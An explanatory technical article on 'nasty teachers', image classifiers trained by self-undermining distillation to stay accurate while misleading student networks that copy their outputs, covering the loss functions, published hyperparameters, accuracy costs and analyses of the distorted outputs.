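# Nasty Teachers: Training Classifiers Whose Outputs Mislead the Models That Copy Them

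## What does distillation take from a teacher, and what is a nasty teacher?

A nasty teacher is an image classifier that is about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same design, but harms any second classifier that learns by imitating its outputs. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed such networks in *Undistillable* as a defence against copying by knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, trains to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use distillation to get a small, fast model out of a large, slow one, but it works equally well for someone who has no right to the large model.

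### Logits, softmax and temperature

For each image, the last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Distillation adds one adjustable number, the temperature T, which divides every logit before softmax:

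$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class i and $q_i$ is its probability. A temperature of 1 gives ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures flatten the distribution.

Take a photograph of a dog, and a classifier with three classes whose logits for that photograph are 8, 4 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
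| Dog | 8 | 0.982 | 0.665 |
| Cat | 4 | 0.018 | 0.245 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 |

At temperature 1, nearly all the probability is on "dog". Cat is about 55 times as probable as truck, but both probabilities are so small that a student would gain almost nothing by matching their ratio. At temperature 4, cat has about a quarter of the probability and truck about a tenth, while the ranking stays the same. Raising the temperature makes the wrong classes probable enough to noticeably affect the training loss, but it adds no information to the logits.

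A copier can soften the teacher's probabilities to any temperature without seeing the logits, as long as it has the full list of ordinary probabilities to enough decimal places. The logarithms of those probabilities equal the logits up to a constant, and adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax output.

### The student's loss

Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is. When the target is a label, the usual measure is cross-entropy. For a single correct class, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to that class. The dog classifier's probability of 0.982 gives a cross-entropy of 0.018, while a probability of 0.5 would give 0.69.

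When the target is a whole set of probabilities, the usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It grows fastest when the teacher puts a lot of probability on a class and the student puts very little on it.

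The student's loss combines the two measures. For an image with label y, it is

$$\alpha\,\tau_s^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma_{\tau_s}(z_T),\,\sigma_{\tau_s}(z_S)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(z_S),\,y\big)$$

where $z_T$ and $z_S$ are the logits of teacher and student, $\sigma_{\tau_s}$ is softmax at the student's chosen temperature $\tau_s$, σ is softmax at temperature 1, and CE is cross-entropy. The distillation weight α sets how much of the loss comes from matching the teacher. Ma and colleagues use 0.9 by default, which leaves a tenth for the labels.

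The loss comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They include the factor $\tau_s^2$ because the gradients from the teacher's softened outputs shrink roughly as one over the square of the temperature. Without the factor, raising the temperature would also shift the balance of training towards the labels.

The two halves of the loss treat a student differently if it swaps the teacher's logits for cat and truck, giving 8 for dog, 0 for cat and 4 for truck. Its cross-entropy against the label is 0.018, the same as the teacher's, because the label term depends only on the probability of "dog". The KL term penalizes the swap. The divergence is 0.07 at temperature 1 and 0.15 at temperature 4, where multiplying by 16 raises it to about 2.5. The gradient on the student's cat logit is then about 35 times larger than at temperature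 1.

### What the wrong classes carry

A label gives only the correct class of an image, such as "dog". Hinton and colleagues argued that a trained network's probabilities for the wrong classes contain much of what it has learned about how to generalise. In their example, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a much smaller one, and the ratio between the two reflects what the network has learned about cars. These probabilities also vary between images of the same class. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 might get the reverse. A student that matches these probabilities learns which 2s look like 3s, information that the labels don't contain.

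They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network trained with strong regularisation and on images shifted by up to two pixels made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained without either made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20, it made only 74 errors, even though its own training images were not shifted.

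In a second experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors occurred because the student's built-in offset for the class 3 was far too low. When the researchers raised the offset to the value that worked best on the test set, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. Choosing the value this way makes the result look slightly better than it should.

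Distillation can also transfer most of the advantage of a system that needs much more computation. In speech recognition, Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten networks, which raised accuracy on individual frames of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single network of the original size, distilled from the ten, reached 60.8%.

### Why an owner might object

That efficiency is a problem for anyone who sells access to a model but wants to keep the model itself private. Many owners release a classifier only as a black box, a program or online service that accepts an image and returns an output but hides the weights and code. Ma and colleagues say owners may do this to keep their lead when a model was expensive to develop, or because they can't legally or ethically share its training data. Distillation still works on a black box because it needs only inputs and outputs.

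In slides for their conference talk, Ma and colleagues describe two situations in which someone might copy a network. In a machine-learning competition, every entrant has the same training images, so a rival can distil the leader's network from its logits in the standard way. Customers of a commercial service do not have the training data, so a copier there has to use data-free distillation, which generates synthetic images and trains the student on the teacher's responses to them. These methods reconstruct something like the original training images from the trained network, so the owner may have a privacy problem as well as a commercial one.

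Both situations assume that the copier gets a score for every class. If a service returned only the predicted class, it would reveal no wrong-class probabilities, and neither the loss above nor a defence against it would apply in the same form.

### The nasty teacher's two aims

Ma and colleagues define a nasty teacher by what it has to achieve. It should classify nearly as well as a normal teacher, a network of the same kind trained only on the true labels. And it should significantly degrade students that distil from it. They measure the damage against the student baseline, the accuracy that the student's architecture reaches from labels alone, with no teacher. By that measure it isn't enough for the copier to gain nothing; the copier has to end up worse off than if they had ignored the teacher. (Later researchers have proposed other yardsticks for the word "undistillable".)

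The two aims need not conflict, as the swapped dog classifier shows. Only its wrong classes had changed places, so its cross-entropy and its answer were the same as the original's. Hinton and colleagues had already noticed that ordinary training barely constrains a network's very negative logits. A nasty teacher's training uses this freedom to push its softened outputs away from those of a normally trained network while still teaching it to predict the correct labels.

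Ma and colleagues distinguish nasty teachers from backdoored models, which also appear to work normally. In a backdoor attack, someone adds doctored examples to the training data so that the model works on most inputs but fails on those that contain a chosen pattern, which harms the model's own users. A nasty teacher has no such pattern and keeps working for its users, but distilling from it harms the student, whatever the student's architecture. The motive also differs, because the owner of a nasty teacher is defending a product rather than sabotaging someone else's.

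Watermarking is closer in purpose. An owner who builds a watermark into a network can later use it to prove that a suspect model is theirs. Ma and colleagues object that this detects theft but doesn't prevent cloning. Some earlier defences did try to hinder thieves, typically ones who query a black-box model with their own images and train on its answers. According to Ma and colleagues, none had dealt with distillation.

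### The datasets and the networks

Most of the evidence on nasty teachers comes from three collections of small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so random guessing gets 10% right. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images of the same size, but in 100 classes with 500 training images each, so guessing gets 1%. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images, with 500 training images per class according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*, so guessing gets 0.5%.

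On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues use one teacher, ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network (a network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). The students are a plain five-layer convolutional network, two small residual networks (ResNetC-20 and ResNetC-32), and another ResNet-18. For the other two datasets, they largely follow the choice of networks in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019). The teachers are ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and ResNeXt-29, a related design with many parallel branches inside each block. The students are ResNet-18 and two networks designed for devices with little computing power, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2. Ma and colleagues also pair each teacher with a student of the same architecture.

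The gap in size is large. According to a listing on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, typical CIFAR-100 versions of these networks have 1.3 million parameters for ShuffleNetV2, 2.4 million for MobileNetV2, 11.2 million for ResNet-18 and 23.7 million for ResNet-50. The ResNeXt-29 that Yuan and colleagues use has about 34.5 million.

### A bad teacher is not a nasty one

Yuan and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 and got 68.38% accuracy from labels alone and 71.05% with a fully trained ResNet-18 as teacher. That is a gain of 2.67 percentage points, the unit used here for all differences in accuracy. They then used a ResNet-18 teacher that had trained for a single pass through the data and classified only 15.48% of images correctly. MobileNetV2 still gained 2.27 points.

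That counts against the view that students benefit mainly from a teacher's information about which classes resemble each other. Yuan and colleagues argue that softened targets also work as regularisation by stopping the student from becoming overconfident. Label smoothing, which reserves a little of each label's probability for all the classes, has much the same effect. They built an artificial teacher that gives 99% probability to the correct class and splits the rest evenly among the others, then softened its output with a high temperature. This teacher contains no information about which classes are alike, yet MobileNetV2 gained 2.50 points from it, nearly as much as from the real network.

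This result calls for some caution, because they searched for the best training settings, and a student can do well with a poor teacher partly by giving it little weight. The experiment with the missing 3s also clearly shows that wrong-class probabilities can carry knowledge. But on CIFAR-100, students seem able to get most of the usual gain without that knowledge. An owner who only removed the similarity information from a classifier's outputs, say by spreading the leftover probability evenly, would probably still help the copier. To push students below their baseline, the owner has to train the classifier to give misleading outputs.

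## How is a nasty teacher trained?

Ma and colleagues named their training method self-undermining knowledge distillation, and it takes two rounds. In the first, the owner trains an ordinary classifier on the true labels. In the second, the owner freezes that classifier, which now serves as the reference network, and trains another network to predict the labels while keeping its softened outputs as different as possible from the reference's. The second network is the nasty teacher, and it is the only one the owner releases. (Ma and colleagues call the reference the "adversarial network", but it has nothing to do with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier.)

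The two networks normally share an architecture and training images, so the owner needs no extra data. In the code that Ma and colleagues released, one script trains the reference from scratch and another loads its saved weights to train the nasty teacher. The extra computation comes mainly from training two networks instead of one. In *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, Kundu, Sun and colleagues gave both networks the same full schedule of 160 passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Training the nasty teacher is also slower than training the reference, because every batch of images must go through both networks.

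After training, the defence adds no computation, since the released network has the same size and speed as an ordinary one. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, contrast this kind of defence with methods that leave a trained model unchanged and alter its predictions before returning them.

### The objective

For an image with label y, the nasty teacher's loss is

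$$\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(z_N),\,y\big) - \omega\,\tau_A^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma_{\tau_A}(z_N),\,\sigma_{\tau_A}(z_R)\big)$$

where $z_N$ and $z_R$ are the logits of the nasty teacher and the reference. Training adjusts only the nasty teacher's weights. The two measures are the same as in the student's loss, but the divergence now has a minus sign, so the network lowers its loss by moving away from the reference instead of towards it.

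The cross-entropy term, at temperature 1, keeps the classifier accurate. The divergence term compares the two networks' outputs at a higher temperature, $\tau_A$, and the factor $\tau_A^2$ has the same purpose as in the student's loss. The undermining weight ω sets how much accuracy can be lost for a given amount of divergence.

On their conference poster, Ma and colleagues say they aim to leave a copier nothing useful to distil, but their training objective doesn't include a copier. It measures distance from a normal network and relies on that distance to mislead copiers. Some other defences include a stand-in for the copier. Ye and colleagues describe one called maximizing angular deviation, which alters a model's predictions so that the copier's gradient points in a wrong direction. It uses a randomly initialised network to estimate that gradient.

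### Which way round is the divergence?

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters because it weights each class by its probability in the first argument. Ma and colleagues put the nasty teacher first, as in the formula above. Ye and colleagues write the objective with the reference network first and without a temperature. Both versions drive the networks' outputs apart, but they reward different changes.

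When the nasty teacher's softened probabilities q come first in the divergence and the reference's p come second, class i adds $q_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$. This term is large when the nasty teacher gives a high probability to a class that has a low probability under the reference. A class adds nothing if the nasty teacher gives it zero probability.

For the dog photograph at temperature 4, the reference gives 0.665 to dog, 0.245 to cat and 0.090 to truck. If the nasty teacher keeps dog at 0.665 and puts all the rest on cat, the divergence is 0.10. Putting the rest on truck instead raises it to 0.44, so training pushes the teacher towards the less plausible mistake.

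With the reference first, class i adds $p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which grows without limit as $q_i$ approaches zero. Halving the nasty teacher's probability for a class therefore adds most to the divergence when the reference gives that class a high probability. Each halving for cat adds about 0.17, while each halving for truck adds about 0.06. This version would suppress cat, the plausible class that a student could learn most from, whereas the version with the nasty teacher first raises the implausible class.

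The two orders of the divergence also differ in whether the loss has a lower bound. With the nasty teacher first, it does, because the divergence can't exceed minus the logarithm of the reference's smallest probability. With the reference first, the network can keep reducing the loss indefinitely by making the logits of wrong classes more and more negative, which doesn't raise the cross-entropy. In practice, training eventually stops, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits how negative the logits become.

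It isn't clear which version produced the published results. Kundu and colleagues put the nasty teacher first in their formulas, as do Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) in *Distilling the Undistillable*. But both groups also write the ordinary distillation loss with the student first, the reverse of the usual definition, so their formulas are weak evidence of the order used in their computations.

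A likely source of the confusion is PyTorch, the software library the released code runs on. Its built-in KL function takes the network in training as the first argument and the fixed target as the second, but it weights the classes by the target. Anyone who calls the function in the usual way and copies the argument order into a formula will write the nasty network first, even though the computation has the reference first. That would explain the version in Ye and colleagues. However, Ma and colleagues write the student's loss in the standard order, with the teacher first, so their order in the nasty objective may be deliberate.

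Jandial and colleagues' measurements are weak evidence in the other direction. They found a divergence between nasty teachers and the corresponding normal ones of 0.44 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 14.6 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and 10.5 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. At temperature 20, the setting for CIFAR-100, a divergence of 14.6 with the nasty teacher first would require the normal teacher's logits to lie at least 200 apart on some images, far more than ordinary image classifiers produce. So they probably either measured at a lower temperature or put the normal teacher first.

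### A worked example

The following illustrative calculation is not from any of the papers. It uses the formula with the nasty teacher first and sets ω = 0.04 and $\tau_A$ = 4, so the divergence is multiplied by 0.04 × 16 = 0.64.

There are ten classes. For one image, the reference gives the true class a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0. At temperature 4 that makes 0.575 for the true class and 0.047 for each of the other nine. Suppose the nasty teacher may divide its probability only between the true class and one wrong class, its secondary peak. Then one number describes its output: the gap d between the two logits. With P for the softened probability of the true class, the loss is

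$$\ln(1+e^{-d}) - 0.64\left[P\ln\frac{P}{0.575} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{0.047}\right], \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/4}}$$

The table compares the best value of d with three other outputs.

| Output for the image | True class / largest wrong class at T = 1 | The same at T = 4 | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.9996 / 0.00005 | 0.575 / 0.047 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.000 |
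| Everything on the true class | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.553 | −0.354 |
| Best secondary peak (d = 2.65) | 0.934 / 0.066 | 0.660 / 0.340 | 0.068 | 0.762 | −0.420 |
| Tie between the two classes | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.110 | −0.017 |

The best output is close to 93/7 at temperature 1 and 66/34 at temperature 4. To find it, set the derivative of the loss with respect to d to zero. With p for the true class's probability at temperature 1, that gives

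$$1-p = 0.16\,P(1-P)\left(2.5 - \frac{d}{4}\right)$$

The left side is how strongly the cross-entropy pushes the gap wider, and the right side is how strongly the divergence pushes it narrower. Both sides are about 0.066 at d = 2.65.

The difference in temperature makes this trade-off possible. In normal use, the classifier gives the right answer 93% confidence, but softening the same output at temperature 4 to train a student gives a wrong class a third of the probability. This output adds 0.068 to the owner's loss through cross-entropy and subtracts 0.49 through the divergence term. Putting all the probability on the true class would add no cross-entropy and subtract 0.35.

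An output that puts all its probability on the true class is the same as the label, so a student that copies it learns roughly what it would have learned from labels alone. Yet this output's divergence from the reference is nearly three quarters of the best output's. An owner therefore can't take a large divergence as proof that a teacher will do harm.

In this example, the nasty teacher does better by concentrating the wrong probability in one secondary peak than by splitting it equally between two, which gives a loss of −0.381 at best. Real networks use one set of weights for many images, so they may not reach such a simple optimum.

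The example also suggests how a nasty teacher could lose accuracy. The true class leads by 10 logits in the reference's output, but by only 2.65 in the nasty teacher's. The smaller lead can be enough for an easy image, but on a harder one the secondary peak might exceed the true class's logit.

### The published settings, and a missing factor of ten

The published values of the undermining weight disagree for CIFAR-10.

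| Experiments | ω, CIFAR-10 | ω, CIFAR-100 | ω, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, main experiments | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Ma and colleagues, data-free distillation | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| Kundu and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Jandial and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Ma and colleagues set the temperature $\tau_A$ to 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the other two datasets, except in the data-free experiments, where they used 4 to train a nasty ResNet-34 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their other training settings were conventional. They trained the residual networks by stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, which they cut in steps.

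The value of 0.004 is probably a misprint for 0.04. The instructions for the released code don't include the value, which is in separate settings files. But Jandial and colleagues list 0.04 and say they used the same models and training configurations as that code. Kundu and colleagues also give 0.04, citing Ma and colleagues.

The range of weights that Ma and colleagues tested also suggests that the CIFAR-10 default is 0.04 rather than 0.004. On CIFAR-100, they varied ω from 0 to 0.01, with their default of 0.005 in the middle. On CIFAR-10, they varied it from 0 to 0.1, so 0.04 would be well inside the range, while 0.004 would be close to the bottom.

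The factor of ten would matter in the worked example. With ω = 0.004, the best output with a visible secondary peak is about 99.8/0.2 at temperature 1 and 82/18 at temperature 4. This output is only a local optimum, because putting all the probability on the true class gives a slightly lower loss. The secondary peak gives the lower loss only when ω is above about 0.012. Real training could still stop at the local optimum, so this is weak evidence about the value that Ma and colleagues used, but anyone who tries to reproduce their CIFAR-10 results from the text alone should know about the factor of ten.

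The value of ω alone also understates the weight on the divergence, because the objective multiplies ω by the square of the temperature. The total weight is 0.64 for CIFAR-10 (with ω = 0.04), 2 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Tiny-ImageNet. These weights don't directly measure the divergence's influence on training, because divergences are usually smaller at temperature 20 than at temperature 4. They do show that the second term is more than a minor correction to the first.

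### Turning the weight up and down

Ma and colleagues report that students got worse with every value of the weight ω they tried. They must mean every value above zero, because at zero the objective is plain cross-entropy, which produces a normal teacher. A larger ω made the nasty teacher more harmful to students but also less accurate.

An owner can therefore trade accuracy for more harm to students, and how much accuracy to give up is partly a commercial question. Someone who sells predictions may not want to lose half a percentage point of accuracy on every customer's images to hinder a copier who may never appear. An owner who expects to be copied may willingly give up more. The training loss doesn't measure harm to students, so the owner has to train several nasty teachers, distil students from each and compare the results.

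### Does the reference have to be the same kind of network?

The objective only requires the reference to produce logits for the same classes as the nasty teacher, so the two can have different architectures. To test whether the choice of architecture matters, Ma and colleagues trained three nasty ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each against a different reference: another ResNet-18, the plain five-layer convolutional network (CNN) and ResNeXt-29. They then distilled the same four students from each teacher. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to a normal ResNet-18 for the teachers and to the student baseline for the students.

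| Reference network | Nasty teacher's accuracy | Plain CNN student | ResNetC-20 student | ResNetC-32 student | ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.56% (−0.57) | −4.18 | −4.27 | −3.35 | −1.72 |
| Plain CNN | 93.82% (−1.31) | −9.52 | −3.96 | −2.64 | −1.08 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 94.55% (−0.58) | −3.89 | −4.11 | −3.56 | −1.38 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that a weak reference such as the plain CNN can make a nasty teacher less effective. The results for the three residual students support this, since each loses slightly less accuracy than with the ResNet-18 reference, but the plain CNN student clearly contradicts it by losing more than twice as much. Perhaps a teacher trained to avoid the outputs of a plain CNN is especially hard for another plain CNN to learn from, but one student is weak evidence for that. The teacher itself also lost more than twice as much accuracy with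 the weak reference.

ResNeXt-29 and ResNet-18 are nearly interchangeable as references, with none of the four students differing by more than 0.34 points between them. On CIFAR-10, Kundu and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.18 points between repeated runs of ordinary students distilled from nasty teachers, so gaps of a few tenths may well be noise. These results give no reason to depart from Ma and colleagues' recommendation to use the same architecture for both networks as a convenient default, although that default also makes the method "self-undermining".

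Jandial and colleagues changed the reference more radically by using a finished nasty teacher as the reference for training another network. The new network has to classify correctly while producing outputs that differ from the reference's already distorted ones. Repeating this step gives a sequence of networks, and they used the first or second one after the original nasty teacher as an improved defence.

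On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 harmed the student more than the original nasty teacher did. The plain CNN reached 80.13% accuracy when it learned from the new network and 82.27% when it learned from the original. The new teacher was also less accurate, at 92.99% against 94.28%, which might have explained the student's lower accuracy. To check, Jandial and colleagues stopped an ordinary nasty teacher's training early, when its accuracy was 93.02%, and the CNN that learned from it reached 84.62%. The teacher's lower accuracy therefore doesn't explain the extra damage, which must come from the changed outputs. The new teacher is 2.10 points less accurate than a normal ResNet-18, and for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 the drop was 2.52 points.

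### What the owner gives up

Ma and colleagues give the accuracy gap between a nasty teacher and a normal one as less than 1% in their introduction and at most about 2% in their discussion of the results. The largest gap in their tables is 2.60 percentage points.

| Dataset | Network | Normal accuracy (%) | Nasty accuracy (%) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.13 | 94.56 | 0.57 |
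| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 95.42 | 94.54 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 77.42 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 76.97 | 76.12 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.12 | 77.14 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | 81.85 | 80.26 | 1.59 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 58.73 | 57.77 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 62.01 | 60.06 | 1.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt-29 | 62.81 | 60.21 | 2.60 |

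Six of the nine nasty teachers keep their accuracy loss within the 1% given in the introduction, two of them barely. The other three are ResNeXt-29 on both of the harder datasets and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, the networks an owner would have most reason to protect. On those two datasets, the accuracy loss increases from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-29.

It is fairer to compare these losses with the accuracy the owner gained by building a better network than with the overall accuracy of 80%, which makes them look small. On CIFAR-100, a normal ResNet-50 beats a normal ResNet-18 by 0.68 points. Nasty training lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.98 points, leaving it slightly less accurate than the normal ResNet-18, which has half as many parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, the nasty ResNeXt-29 is likewise less accurate than the normal ResNet-50.

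Later researchers mostly found broadly similar accuracy losses. On CIFAR-100, a nasty ResNet-50 lost 0.98 points for Ma and colleagues, 1.47 for Kundu and colleagues, 0.56 for Jandial and colleagues and 0.50 for Ye and colleagues. For ResNet-18, Kundu and colleagues measured a loss of 0.48 points on CIFAR-10, none on CIFAR-100 and 0.99 on Tiny-ImageNet, all close to the original figures. Jandial and colleagues measured a loss of 0.81 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

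The exception is Tiny-ImageNet in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, where a nasty ResNet-50 lost only 0.08 points of accuracy, compared with 1.95 for Ma and colleagues. Ye and colleagues' normal ResNet-50 was also about four points more accurate, at 66.14%, so the two groups evidently trained their networks differently. A nasty teacher pushed less strongly away from the reference would also lose little accuracy, but it would probably do less harm to the models that copy it.

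## What do a nasty teacher's outputs look like?

On CIFAR-10, a normal ResNet-18 gives a large softened probability to one class, while a nasty ResNet-18 gives large ones to several. Ma and colleagues plotted both networks' outputs for a few photographs, and all of them showed this pattern. The nasty network's outputs resemble the one that lowered the loss in the worked example, but with more than one wrong class involved. Ma and colleagues suggest that bird and dog might both get high probabilities for the same image, but they don't report how often this happens.

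Kundu and colleagues saw much the same in a larger network, a nasty ResNet-50 also trained on CIFAR-10. Its outputs had several peaks too large to ignore, while the normal ResNet-50's had mainly one. Jandial and colleagues report that a few wrong classes score almost as high as the correct one and the others score almost zero. They add that the peaks are usually few compared with the number of classes, and that the networks they trained with a nasty teacher as the reference have more peaks.

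These observations all come from example images. None of the three groups counted peaks across a test set, so we don't know what share of images produce them or how many wrong classes get a peak for a typical image.

### What a user would see

The height of a peak depends on the temperature, and the papers are vague about which one they used. Ma and colleagues say they applied softmax with a temperature but don't give the value. It was probably 4, which they used to train their CIFAR-10 teachers. Kundu and colleagues describe their plots as the response "after the softmax layer", which could mean ordinary probabilities or softened ones. Jandial and colleagues give temperatures for one figure, which shows the same output at temperatures of 4 and 50. They refer to the panel at 4 when they describe the near-ties.

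In normal use, the classifier outputs probabilities at temperature 1, where the peaks on wrong classes are much lower. Softening at temperature T takes the T-th root of the ratio between any two probabilities, so raising the softened ratio to the power T recovers the ordinary ratio. The table gives the ordinary ratio for a wrong class whose softened probability is 90%, 80% or 50% of the correct class's.

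| Wrong class relative to the correct class, softened | Ordinary ratio, if softened at 4 | Ordinary ratio, if softened at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.000001 |

On CIFAR-10, a wrong class that is "almost as high" as the correct one at temperature 4 would still be conspicuous in ordinary use. If its probability at that temperature were 0.9 times that of the correct class, and no other classes were involved, the user would see about 60% for the correct class and 40% for the wrong one. A customer who relies on the classifier's confidence might well notice, even though its accuracy had hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, where nasty training uses temperature 20, the same ratio would leave the classifier about 89% confident in the correct class, and a wrong class half as high as the correct one at that temperature would be practically invisible in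 ordinary use.

A copier can recover such a peak by softening the ordinary probabilities, but a peak of one in a million is recoverable only if the service returns at least six decimal places. If the owner rounded the probabilities to four, the peak would be lost to the copier too, and the outputs would do less of the intended harm.

Whether a class scores almost zero also depends on the temperature. A wrong class with 1% of the correct class's probability at temperature 4 has 69% of it at temperature 50. Jandial and colleagues noticed that differences among the low-scoring classes, hidden at temperature 4, became visible at 50. So the nasty teacher still gives these classes distinct logits, but the differences barely affect a student trained at temperature 4.

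### How far are the outputs from normal?

Jandial and colleagues measured a nasty ResNet-18's KL divergence from normal as 14.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on CIFAR-10. At face value, the divergence is about 33 times larger on CIFAR-100.

Some of that difference is probably real, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes among which the outputs can differ, and the total weight on the divergence during its training is about three times as large. But much of it may come from scaling. The published values may include the squared temperature from the training objective, which is 16 for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100. If they do, the divergences without it are 0.028 and 0.037, and the gap between the datasets nearly disappears.

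A value of 14.6 is hard to explain without a factor like this. At temperature 20, it would require an implausibly wide spread of logits. At temperature 1, a normal teacher often gives nearly all its probability to one class. If the nasty teacher also ranks that class highest out of 100, it must give the class a probability of at least 0.01, so the divergence with the normal teacher as the first argument is at most about ln 100, or 4.6.

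Dividing by the square of the temperature gives 0.028, which seems too small for the peaks in the CIFAR-10 figures. The reference output in the worked example has 0.575 on the correct class and 0.047 on each of the other nine. Raising one wrong class to 0.10 at the expense of the other eight gives a divergence of 0.026, but a peak of 0.10 is not "almost as high" as one of 0.575. Raising that class to 0.25 gives a divergence of 0.28, well above 0.028.

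PyTorch's KL function may explain the missing factor of ten, because by default it also divides the result by the number of classes. Undoing both divisions and multiplications gives the last column below.

| Nasty teacher | Published divergence | Without the squared temperature | Also multiplied by the number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 14.6 | 0.037 | 3.7 |
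| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 10.5 | 0.026 | 2.6 |

The last column fits the description of a few high peaks fairly well. At temperature 20, a normal teacher's probabilities for 100 classes are all quite close to 0.01. Dividing the probability equally between three classes instead would give a divergence of about 3.5, and between seven, about 2.7. This reconstruction is guesswork, because Jandial and colleagues don't give the temperature, order of arguments or scaling for these measurements. For the same reason, the measurements are not a reliable way to compare the two datasets.

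Comparisons within a dataset are safer. Jandial and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks from the sequence that begins with the nasty teacher, each trained to differ from the one before. The average was much closer to the normal teacher than the nasty teacher was, with divergences of 0.25, 5.8 and 5.3, in the order of the table. That is a reduction of 44%, 60% and 49%. Averaging networks with identical outputs would have changed nothing, so at least some of the wrong peaks must differ from one network to the next. (The later networks may also be closer to normal individually, because moving away from a nasty teacher can mean moving back towards a normal one.)

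### Features and logits

To find where in the network the change occurs, Ma and colleagues compared the outputs with the features, the 512 numbers that ResNet-18 first computes from an image. The last layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus an offset. It can easily tell two classes apart if their features are well separated.

They plotted the features and the logits with t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. This method draws points from a space of many dimensions on a flat page, and tries to keep each point near its original neighbours. It starts by turning distances into probabilities. For points $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the original space, and their positions $y_i$ and $y_j$ on the page, it computes

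$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2s_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2s_i^2}}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The width $s_i$ is smaller where points are crowded. The method averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ to get one value per pair, then moves the points to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The resulting plot is usually reliable about which points are close neighbours but much less so about the distance between two clusters, and a cluster's position on the page means nothing by itself.

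In the plots of the features, the classes were about as well separated in the nasty ResNet-18 as in the normal one, as expected of a network that still classifies well. Jandial and colleagues got the same result for a nasty ResNet-18 and for two later networks in their sequence. By contrast, Ma and colleagues describe the logits as heavily shifted.

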